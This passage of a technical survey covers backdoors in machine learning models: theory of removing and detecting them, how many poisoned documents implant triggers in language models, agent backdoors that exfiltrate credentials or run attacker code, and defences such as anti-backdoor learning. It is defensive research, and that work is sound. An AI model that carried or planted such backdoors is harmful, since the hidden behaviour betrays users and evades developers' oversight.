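The method works because u and x\* ⊕ u are each uniformly random on their own, even though together they determine x\*. The attacker therefore can't steer either query towards the trigger by choosing x\*. Each query contains the trigger with probability 1/32, and a query that contains it gets a wrong answer half the time. The two queries can't both contain it, so one round fails with probability 2 × 1/64, or about 3 per cent. If the defender runs the procedure nine times with fresh random strings and takes the majority answer, the error probability falls to about three in a million.

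Randomised smoothing, by contrast, queries points close to x\*. An attacker who controls the model can make it wrong throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. The parity method spreads its queries over all possible inputs, and the model can't be wrong on many of those without failing an ordinary accuracy test.

### Fourier-heavy functions

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use the Fourier expansion to cover more than parities, writing bits and outputs as ±1. They call a function *τ-heavy* if each of its coefficients c(S) is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. A parity is 1-heavy because its only nonzero coefficient is 1, and three-bit majority is ½-heavy. Any Boolean function of degree d is 2^(1 − d)-heavy. Majority on 101 bits has coefficients as small as 10⁻¹⁶, so it is τ-heavy only for a τ too small to be useful.

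A rare trigger hardly affects the large coefficients. With the ten-bit pattern from the earlier calculation, g keeps the coefficients of f, each multiplied by 1 − 1/1024, and gains many new ones, none larger than 1/1024. The defence keeps the large coefficients and discards the rest.

It begins with the 1989 Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the suspect model at well-chosen points and lists the sets S with large coefficients. The list includes every set whose coefficient is at least 2τ/3 and none whose coefficient is below τ/2. If the suspect model is accurate enough, each of its coefficients is within τ/3 of the corresponding coefficient of the clean τ-heavy function. A clean coefficient of at least τ therefore remains at least 2τ/3 and is listed, while a clean coefficient of zero becomes at most τ/3 and is not, so the list is the same whatever the attacker did.

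The defender then ignores the suspect model and estimates each listed coefficient from m fresh, correctly labelled examples:

c(S) ≈ average of (label · ∏ xᵢ over i in S)

The cleaned model is the weighted sum of products with these coefficients, or the sign of that sum if the labels are ±1. It takes only the list from the supplied model.

For ±1 labels, the guarantee has these conditions:

- The inputs are uniformly random bit strings.
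- The correct labels agree with some τ-heavy Boolean function on all but a share ε₀ of inputs, where ε₀ is at most (τ/12)².
- The suspect model also errs on at most a share ε₀ of inputs.

The defender can then reach any error rate ε₁ above 4ε₀, using a number of examples proportional to 1/(τ²(ε₁ − 4ε₀)), apart from logarithmic terms and a security parameter. Except with negligible probability, the distribution of cleaned models is the same as if the attacker had supplied a clean function. The cleaned model can still be wrong at x\*, but only in ways that an honest model might be.

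For three-bit majority, the limit (τ/12)² is 1/576. A nine-bit trigger makes the model wrong on 1 input in 1,024, which is within the limit. An eight-bit trigger makes it wrong on 1 in 512, which is above the limit, but the defender can detect this by measuring accuracy on enough labelled examples. The only conditions the defender has to take on trust are those about the task.

A defender with labelled examples could also train a new model, so removal is worthwhile only when it is faster. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that removal takes polynomial time for functions whose degree is about log n. The standard method of learning such functions from random examples takes about n^(log n) time, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time learning method exists. However, the supplied model must be very accurate. With 128 bits and degree 7, τ is 1/64 and the model may be wrong on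 at most 1.7 inputs in a million.

### Linear functions of real numbers

If the correct output is close to a linear function of n real numbers, the defender can clean one answer at a time without labelled examples. The defender draws two random points on a straight line through x\*, because the parity trick's x\* − u may lie outside the permitted inputs. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the permitted inputs. Two values determine a linear function along a line, so the defender extrapolates from the model's outputs at the two points to x\*. The defender repeats this over many such lines and takes the median as the final answer.

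The theorem assumes that inputs are uniform over a convex region. It also assumes that, on at least 99 per cent of inputs, the correct labels lie within δ/(20n) of a linear function and the model's outputs lie within δ/(20n) of the labels. The cleaned answer is then within δ of the linear function's value at every x\*, with overwhelming probability. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, but the error can grow by a factor of 20n. The error grows because random points in many dimensions tend to lie far from x\* and at similar distances from it, so extrapolation magnifies small errors. A similar method works for polynomials of degree d, where the error grows roughly like (nd²)ᵈ.

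These defences don't depend on how the model works, so in principle they apply to transformers. A transformer that had perfectly learned four-bit parity on 40-bit strings, as several did in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, would meet every condition, and would still do so with an error rate of 0.7 per cent. Language models are far from meeting the conditions. Their inputs are not uniform, and a model that is accurate on real text may not be accurate on the random strings of tokens that a defender would have to submit. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to any language task are close to a τ-heavy function or a low-degree polynomial either. Some such structure is necessary, because Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that querying the suspect model is no better than collecting labelled examples when the function is completely unstructured. They call their results preliminary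 evidence.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Removing backdoors without first detecting them is appealing because detection is sometimes impossible. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first produces a classifier and a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly and flip the classifier's output. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. The paper's two main theorems differ in what the person checking the classifier can see.

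An attacker can plant a backdoor in any model if the checker can only run the classifier. The construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The backdoor activates when the input carries a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, and the backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent. Because such a checker could estimate average sensitivity from random flips, the estimate must be practically the same for both models.

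If the checker can also read the weights and the training data, the result covers only certain training methods, in which the network's first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker runs the normal procedure on the normal data but tampers with the random numbers. Detecting this would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard, such as certain lattice problems.

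The second result limits how well robustness can be certified. Suppose a training method always produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, but an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method. The backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. An efficient certifier that never approved a vulnerable classifier would therefore have to reject nearly all the robust classifiers the method produces, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones.

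The argument applies to every classifier if the certifier can only run it. If the certifier can also read the weights, the argument applies only where someone has shown that a backdoor can be undetectable even to a reader of the weights. It also concerns certifying a classifier as supplied, which randomised smoothing doesn't do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that adding noise to the input can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how much the attacker may change the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for larger changes.

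The result for query-only checkers applies to transformers, but the one for checkers who read the weights does not. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this kind of construction to deep networks, starting from random Gaussian matrices. Kaneko also cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who compiled cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights.

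Detection can be hard even without cryptography. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers networks with ReLU activations and a trigger much like the fixed pattern above, in which particular values at known positions force one output whatever the rest of the input contains. Deciding whether such a trigger exists is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. Even checking a proposed trigger is difficult, because it has to work on every possible input. This is a worst-case result, and short triggers can be much easier to detect. With ten known bit positions, a defender could try all 1,024 patterns on a few dozen random inputs each.

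### Which classes of functions can be defended

A defender may not need to inspect the whole model in advance if it is possible to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from that distribution.
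3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* from the same class that differs from f at x\* but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, including a full description of the function, and has to say which.

In the work on removal, the attacker picks an input for a task it did not set, whereas here the attacker sets the task and the input is random. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it freely could make f and f\* look alike. For the ten-bit trigger in the earlier calculation, the attacker could choose which ten bits of x\* to use but not their values.

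With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of outputs. The defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − C·d·ε for some constant C, or one half, whichever is greater. So a backdoor is easy to recognise if it affects far fewer than one input in d.

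The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and labels them with the suspect function. This sample has at least a four-in-five chance of containing none of the inputs the attacker changed. The defender uses these examples to predict the output for the input in question, repeats this with fresh samples, and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. A function learned from ordinary examples tends not to reproduce a rare backdoor, because the backdoor is an exception that other functions in the class don't share.

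The best general prediction method takes exponential time, but the same defence runs efficiently if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples. For decision trees on uniform inputs, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that needs no learning and only checks how many bits the tree reads before it reaches an answer. Suppose the original tree reads a bits of x\* and the backdoored tree reads b. The two trees must then disagree on every input that matches x\* on all those bits. These make up at least 2^(−a − b) of all inputs, so the backdoor can be rare only if a or b is large. Random inputs seldom follow such long paths, so an unusually long path is a good reason to reject an input. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, for example, at most one input in a thousand reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more.

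Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size. The attacker can use *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that an efficient observer can't distinguish it from another program with the same behaviour. This hides the special case for x\* even from a defender who has the full code.

Large transformers lie somewhere between decision trees and arbitrary circuits, but the theorems don't establish where. If a seven-billion-parameter model's VC dimension were about equal to its parameter count, the first theorem would be useful only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in seven billion. The result on circuits assumes an attacker who can choose any function in the class, and it doesn't show that training would ever produce an obfuscated one.

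### Triggers that attackers plant through labels alone

An attacker who can only add poisoned examples has much less freedom than one who writes the weights. Kaneko proves a formal version of this. Suppose the attacker's secret rule affects training only through the labels of randomly drawn examples. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, then training has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples, drawn in the same way, could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. So no efficient training procedure can plant a rule that is too hard to learn from such examples, such as a signature check.

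The results with sequences of numbers were consistent with this. Kaneko gave a defending model as many labelled examples as the attacker had used. Its accuracy in recognising new triggers was 85 to 93 per cent under the sparse rule and 48 to 51 per cent under the dense one, close to the backdoored models' scores. The theorem's main limitation is that defenders seldom have thousands of inputs labelled as triggered or clean. Access to the weights doesn't provide these labelled inputs, and an attacker can make triggers rare or hard to recognise.

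Some parity triggers are learnable in the sense used here, but probably not by gradient descent. Each correctly labelled string gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the parity, so solving somewhat more than n equations identifies a parity over an n-bit input, however many of those bits it uses. Ordinary training on the same strings is likely to fail when the parity uses many bits. An attacker who sets the weights directly could therefore plant such a trigger, but a poisoner who depends on someone else's training run probably couldn't.

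## How many poisoned examples implant a trigger

An attacker can usually supply only a tiny part of the data for someone else's training run. Developers take much of the text for *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of poisoning at this stage depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. They were testing an assumption from earlier studies that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to write more of it.

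### Gibberish from 250 documents

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a training budget, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of the eight combinations of model size and text amount, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

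The attack aimed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary text openings with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

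Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one.

Testing only three counts of poisoned documents can't locate the minimum precisely. If the number needed had doubled from 120 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, the same runs would have succeeded and failed. However, models of all sizes began to respond to the trigger after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500, so the number needed is unlikely to rise much with model size in this range.

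### Language switching and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German, a subtler behaviour than producing gibberish. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from a published checkpoint halfway through its training. They varied how many examples in a batch (the group used for one parameter update) were poisoned and how often poisoned batches occurred. Across overall poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates.

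The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into a few batches. The researchers suggest that it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, but they did not test this directly. In another experiment, they used only fully poisoned batches, starting from checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches. About four poisoned batches produced a strong backdoor at each checkpoint. With 1,024 examples per batch, that is roughly 4,000 poisoned examples, 16 times the 250 that produced gibberish. The "near-constant" number therefore holds as the amount of clean data changes, but it can differ greatly between behaviours and between ways of arranging the data.

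Further training on clean text weakened the language switch slowly. In one run with five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps that followed. In other runs, the attack was almost perfect at first, but the speed of its decline depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The researchers tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

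They found the same dependence on the count in *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted this formula for the attack success rate with b poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

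success ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86ᵇ)

The fitted formula gives about 17 poisoned examples for a 50 per cent success rate when n is 1,000, and about 20 when n is 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch to German, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate by a factor of 16. At a fixed learning rate, 50 to 90 were enough in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

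In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a much higher threshold for a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent add a command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker once the system date reached a chosen year. Over 161 runs, no backdoor reached 90 per cent success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, success depended largely on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

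Complicated triggers can need even more poisoned examples. Some runs with 10,000 examples missed the target accuracy when Kaneko's triggers required nine strings at once, and most missed it when the triggers required ten.

### Near-trigger accuracy

A backdoor that responded to any odd phrase would soon be noticed, so Souly and colleagues also measured near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when given a similar-looking but wrong trigger. Together with the attack success rate, it measures sensitivity near triggered inputs. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, had a success rate of 96 per cent, a near-trigger accuracy of 93 per cent and an accuracy of 100 per cent without any trigger. If the success rate and near-trigger accuracy come from the same prompts, replacing the true trigger with the similar one changed the model's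 behaviour on at least 89 per cent of them, which is the sum of the two rates minus 100.

A successful hidden backdoor makes the model highly sensitive around the trigger and leaves it normal elsewhere, much like the fixed bit pattern in the Boolean account. Near-trigger accuracy means little by itself, since a model with no backdoor scores 100 per cent. This accuracy also depends on which similar trigger the researchers choose. A phrase that differs from the trigger by one letter is a harder test than one that only has the same number of words.

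In Pythia, near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat during poisoning because the model at first learned a broader rule than the attacker intended. Accuracy without a trigger was unaffected. During later clean training, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100 per cent. Clean training may weaken the whole association, and similar triggers would then stop working first because they activate it less strongly. Souly and colleagues do not test what caused the recovery, but they point out that it gives an attacker a reason to poison the data early.

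Clean examples can also keep a backdoor specific by showing the model when not to react. In the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, the clean examples were the same kinds of request with an earlier date. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2 per cent of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

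### Why the count could matter more than the percentage

Clean text seldom contains the trigger, so it gives the model little evidence against the planted rule. The following simple model, which none of these papers uses, shows what this would imply. Suppose each poisoned example strengthens the association between trigger and output by δ, and each clean training step weakens it by a small share r. If N poisoned examples are spread evenly over M clean steps, the final strength is about

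N·δ · (1 − e^(−rM)) / (rM)

If rM is much smaller than 1, the model forgets little during the run, so the strength is close to N·δ and depends only on the number of poisoned examples. If rM is much larger than 1, the strength approaches (δ/r)·(N/M), which depends on the proportion of poisoned data. At rM = 0.1, the association keeps 95 per cent of its full strength, but in a run 20 times as long it keeps only 43 per cent. The same number of poisoned examples can therefore be enough over a wide range of corpus sizes and still be too few for a much larger corpus.

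Souly and colleagues tested how the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples and how slowly it fades under clean training, and both results are consistent with a small r. Why r is small is conjecture, because they did not vary how often clean documents contain the trigger. Their fine-tuning data always included one refused harmful request for each poisoned example, so the number of these contrasting examples grew with the number of poisoned ones. The clean data that they increased a hundredfold consisted of harmless requests, which have little bearing on the planted rule.

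Larger models may also learn more from each example, and this larger δ would offset the effect of more clean text. This can't explain everything, because the number of poisoned examples also predicted success when the amount of clean text changed and the model stayed the same. But that amount varied only fourfold in the pretraining runs, and the hundredfold changes were all in fine-tuning.

Clean data can also counteract a backdoor without containing its trigger. Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. A hundred such examples reduced the attack success rate of GPT-3.5-Turbo to below 30 per cent, and longer training on them reduced Pythia's to almost zero. The value of r therefore depends on both what the clean data teaches about the planted behaviour and whether it contains the trigger.

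Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a theory of how dilution affects backdoors. They study a single artificial neuron that separates two clouds of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of the training points from one cloud, shifts them a distance α in a fixed direction, and relabels them. If the neuron can't adapt its features to the data, the distance needed for a given success rate grows like π^(−1/2) as π shrinks. If it can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the distance grows only like π^(−1/4). To offset a twentyfold dilution, the attacker needs a trigger about 2.1 times as strong when the neuron can learn this feature, compared with 4.5 times when it can't.

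They describe this as consistent with the results on language models. But the fraction of poisoned data still matters in their theory, and a constant number of poisoned examples would require an exponent of zero. The theory also assumes a neuron that has minimised its average loss over the whole data distribution, whereas a language model in pretraining usually sees each document about once. The theory shows why feature learning makes dilution a weaker defence than linear models suggest, but not why dilution had so little effect in the experiments.

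### Input length as a trigger

A better test of the conjecture would add clean examples that contain the trigger and have the correct output. Length is a convenient trigger for such a test because many ordinary texts already have the chosen length. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that activate when an input has an exact number of tokens, falls within a range of lengths or reaches a minimum length. In the basic experiments, the models sorted news articles into four topics, and the attacker wanted them to output one particular topic whenever the length condition held.

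With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91.43 per cent of the time on average, with a spread of 8.49 points. A clean model gives the attacker's topic about a quarter of the time. The attack hardly affected ordinary performance. Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, was 91.68 per cent accurate after clean training and 91.01 per cent accurate with an exact-length backdoor.

The researchers then mixed in correctly labelled examples that satisfied the length condition. The exact-length backdoor succeeded 96.88 per cent of the time with 20 of these examples and 78.12 per cent with 100. The minimum-length backdoor fell only from 97.96 to 94.90 per cent. A hundred examples that contradicted a narrow trigger therefore weakened it noticeably, whereas tens of thousands of unrelated examples had made little difference to the Llama backdoor. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison,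 but this result supports the view that clean data weakens a backdoor mainly when it is relevant to the planted rule.

The length trigger also shows that a backdoor need not depend on a few tokens. Replacing tokens doesn't change the input's length, so it can't turn this trigger on or off, and a sensitivity measure based on token replacement would miss it. Adding a token anywhere can turn the trigger on if the input is just below the minimum length. In this respect the trigger is more like majority, which depends on a total, than AND, which requires particular values at particular positions.

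Wen and colleagues tested what the model was reacting to in a backdoor that was supposed to activate at 90 tokens. They took texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed the position numbers given to the model. Adding the same amount to every position number had no effect, and neither did adding blank tokens that the model ignored. Doubling the distance between neighbouring positions raised the share of texts that got the attacker's topic from 24.2 to 81.7 per cent, and tripling it raised the share to 100 per cent. The model was therefore using the distances between tokens, which attention depends on in this kind of transformer.

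These backdoors were less precise than those triggered by a phrase. One was meant to make the model reveal its hidden instructions when the input had 64 tokens or more, but it also worked on 15 per cent of inputs with 60 tokens and 55 per cent of inputs with 63. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the position encoding, which gives neighbouring positions similar representations. Training on more clean examples with lengths near the threshold made the boundary sharper, but could also make the attack less successful at lengths where it had been reliable.

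Transformers may still learn a token trigger more easily. When the attack required both a particular token and a minimum length, models trained on an even mixture of cases began to react to the token alone, despite 300 counterexamples in the data. They learned the joint condition only after the researchers added more examples near the length threshold.

### Trigger tokens in distillation

In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". If clean data without the trigger gives little evidence against a backdoor, it should also do little to pass one from teacher to student. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* by training students to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on clean datasets.

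Six existing types of backdoor hardly transferred from teacher models to their students. The backdoored Llama 2 teachers complied with 10 to 93 per cent of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but no student complied with more than 6 per cent. Most of these attacks used rare trigger tokens, which appeared in at most about 1 per cent of the instructions.

The researchers then built triggers from three words that are each common in the distillation data but rarely occur together. These transferred much better, with success rates of up to about 60 per cent in the students. A trigger made of a single token transferred only weakly. To see where the transfer came from, they removed every training example that contained any of the three words, then gradually put those examples back, which made the backdoor stronger. Most of the effect came from examples with exactly one of the words, probably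 because these were by far the most numerous.

Part of a trigger can therefore influence a model without changing its answer. De Muri and colleagues attribute the transfer to the student learning to copy small shifts in the teacher's probabilities when one of the words appears. The teacher's visible behaviour is close to AND, since it needs all three words, but its probabilities change more gradually. Near-trigger accuracy counts only changes in behaviour, so it could be high even for a teacher whose probabilities shift measurably with each word.

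Some of the success rates overstate how much of the backdoor was transferred. A Qwen2.5 student complied with 63.3 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger but also with 45.3 per cent without it, so most of its compliance came from a general weakening of refusal rather than the trigger. The transfer was cleaner when the planted behaviour was answering in French, which a Llama 2 student did on 62.8 per cent of prompts with the trigger and 1.9 per cent without it.

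### Agents and larger models

Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in pretraining could survive realistic fine-tuning and cause harmful actions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained three sizes of Qwen3 on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then turned the models into agents through supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, all with clean data. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or any file path containing a certain company's name, and the planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker.

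| Parameters | Success with file path | Success with rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are higher than ordinary success rates would be, because the researchers tried each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if any attempt ran the command. The poisoned documents behind these figures stated the planted rule in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent worked far less well, with 3.2 per cent success for file paths in the largest model. The file-path backdoor worked equally well on paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned a general pattern.

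All three models read the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their percentage. It suggests that larger models learn more from the same poisoned data or retain more of it, which may have helped offset dilution in the earlier study. The clean fine-tuning also removed much less of the planted behaviour than the stand-in for safety training had. One likely reason is that the stand-in taught the opposite of that behaviour, while ordinary agent training was unrelated to the attacker's command.

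For the rare string, Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison in the largest model. At 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 documents, the attack worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. With twenty times as many documents, it worked on 0.8 per cent, so the difference is probably noise. Each result comes from a single training run. The 2,500 documents are ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, in a smaller model and with 32 attempts per prompt. The figure of 250 documents therefore can't be applied to a backdoor that has to survive further training and produce a specific action.

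The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 250 documents would be about 38 times more diluted than in that model's training data. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but say they could not afford to test this. Many developers also train on selected high-quality text after pretraining, and the effect of this stage on backdoors is unknown. In both pretraining studies, researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so they did not measure how many an attacker would have to publish for enough to pass a developer's filters.

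## Whether triggers are learned before the task

The defender often runs the training and can watch how the model learns from poisoned examples. Gradient training tends to fit the simplest features that predict the labels before more complicated ones, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. A small red square is a much simpler feature than the shape of a dog. If every training image with the square is labeled "dog", a network may learn the square first, and a defender could use the difference in timing to separate the trigger from the task. This hypothesis is about the order of learning, unlike the low-sensitivity bias on Boolean data, which is about the function a network ends up with.

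### Examples whose loss falls fastest

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of using this order as a defence. They poisoned a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images with each of nine attacks and trained WideResNet-16-1, a small convolutional network, on each poisoned dataset. In every case, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data). This loss also tended to fall faster for more successful attacks. They argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this fast drop, because a trigger that is hard to learn needs many more poisoned examples.

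Deleting the images with the lowest loss isn't enough. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 of them. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore hold the losses up artificially. For the first 20 epochs, they replace the loss ℓ on each image with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ = 0.5

A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the image's label a probability of 61 per cent. Training raises the probability when it is below this level and lowers it when it is above. The loss on clean images stays near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that it ends up well below 0.5. The defender then takes the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss and spends the remaining 80 epochs raising the loss on those images while lowering it on the rest. This small sample can be enough because all the poisoned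 images link the same trigger to the same label.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7 to 7.7 per cent, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than without the defence. Some of the improvement may come from random cropping and flipping of the training images. Li and colleagues left these out of the undefended runs because they weaken backdoors, but used them with the defence. The defence worked less well against an attack that blends a second image into the whole picture, perhaps because clean photographs can contain similar patterns.

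### A decoy branch

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, rely on the order of learning and don't need to identify any poisoned images. Before training, they add a shallow branch that runs from the image to the network's final classifier, in parallel with the main network. They train the branch and the main network together, then delete the branch. For WideResNet-16-1, the branch has two convolutional blocks, each with a map that gives more weight to informative regions of the image.

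The first experiment averaged the predictions of the branch and the main network. During the first five epochs, the branch followed the trigger more often than the main network did and was less accurate on clean images.

Their explanation is that the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, so the gradients from those images add up, while the gradients from varied clean images partly cancel. A shallow branch can fit this consistent signal quickly. Once the branch predicts the attacker's label, the combined loss is low, leaving less error for the main network to correct.

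The size of this effect follows from the loss. Let h and m be the probabilities that the branch and the main network give to an image's label. With equal weights, the loss is −log(½h + ½m), and the gradient pushes up the main network's score for that label with a strength of

(1 − m) · m / (m + h)

Without a branch, the strength of the push would be 1 − m, or 0.9 when m is 0.1. If the branch is already 99 per cent confident, the strength falls to 0.083, about an eleventh as much. But the push never reverses. With a perfect branch, the loss is −log(½ + ½m), which is 0.60 when m is 0.1 and reaches zero only when m is 1. The main network can therefore still lower the loss by learning the trigger, but it learns more slowly.

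Zhu and colleagues also measured the gradients at the two outputs and found them almost equal at the start of training. On poisoned images, the branch's gradient soon became more than 20 times as large as the main network's for BadNets, an attack with a small fixed patch, and more than 1,000 times as large for two attacks that leave the labels correct. They conclude that the branch receives nearly all of the training signal. However, the ratio is roughly h(1 − h) / (m(1 − m)), so on any one image it can exceed 1,000 only if m is below about 0.0003 or above about 0.9997. When the label is correct, the higher value of m seems more likely, and the main network would then get little signal because it already fits the label.

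### What happens under long training

The branch's early lead doesn't last. After 200 epochs with the branch as the only defence, the main network followed the trigger 90.8 per cent of the time on average over five attacks, about as often as with no defence.

One reason is that the full method weights each of the two predictions in proportion to its own uncertainty, measured by entropy, so a confident branch gets little weight. This lets the main network learn the easy clean images that the branch learned early, but it also exposes the main network to the poisoned images.

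Zhu and colleagues therefore add four terms to the loss. Two force the branch and the main network to have different features and predictions for the same image. A third pushes each away from the other's average features for that class in the previous epoch, and the last keeps the branch close to its own earlier features. The average attack success rate was 0.5 per cent with all four terms, and 30 per cent or more in every version they tested with fewer. The order of learning thus starts the separation, but the extra terms are needed to maintain it.

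The table gives averages over the attacks tested in each setting, with 10 per cent of the training images poisoned in most cases. The last three rows are for vision transformers.

| Dataset and network | Attacks | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.5%, 93.4% | 94.5%, 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5 | 75.2%, 74.4% | 96.2%, 0.01% |
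| Traffic signs, WideResNet-16-1 | 7 | 96.9%, 96.1% | 91.3%, 0.1% |
| ImageNet, ViT-T/16 | 1 | 71.1%, 69.8% | 97.9%, 0.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-S/16 | 1 | 79.0%, 78.9% | 98.1%, 0.6% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1 | 81.6%, 81.8% | 97.3%, 0.1% |

Against several attacks the success rate was exactly zero, lower than expected from a network that ignores the trigger. A ten-class classifier with 91 per cent accuracy puts about 1 per cent of the images from other classes into any given class. A network that never gives the attacker's label to a triggered image has probably learned to treat the trigger as evidence against that label. The term that forces the predictions apart would encourage this. In one example, the main network confidently put a poisoned image in a class that was neither the attacker's nor the correct one. The attack failed, but the network was still sensitive to the trigger. Zhu and colleagues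 measure only clean accuracy and attack success, which can't detect this sensitivity.

When the trigger is complicated, how well the method works also depends on the size of the branch. The WaNet attack warps the whole image slightly, and the Dynamic attack uses a different pattern for each image. With two blocks in the branch, both attacks succeeded about 1 per cent of the time. With one block, WaNet succeeded 82 per cent of the time and Dynamic 86 per cent. With three blocks, the rates were 80 and 65 per cent. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so would have no direct way to find the right size.

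Zhu and colleagues tried three attacks designed to defeat their method, and none succeeded more than 1.9 per cent of the time. The attacker optimised the triggers on a separate copy of the network for only ten epochs, and their effect didn't carry over to a newly trained network.

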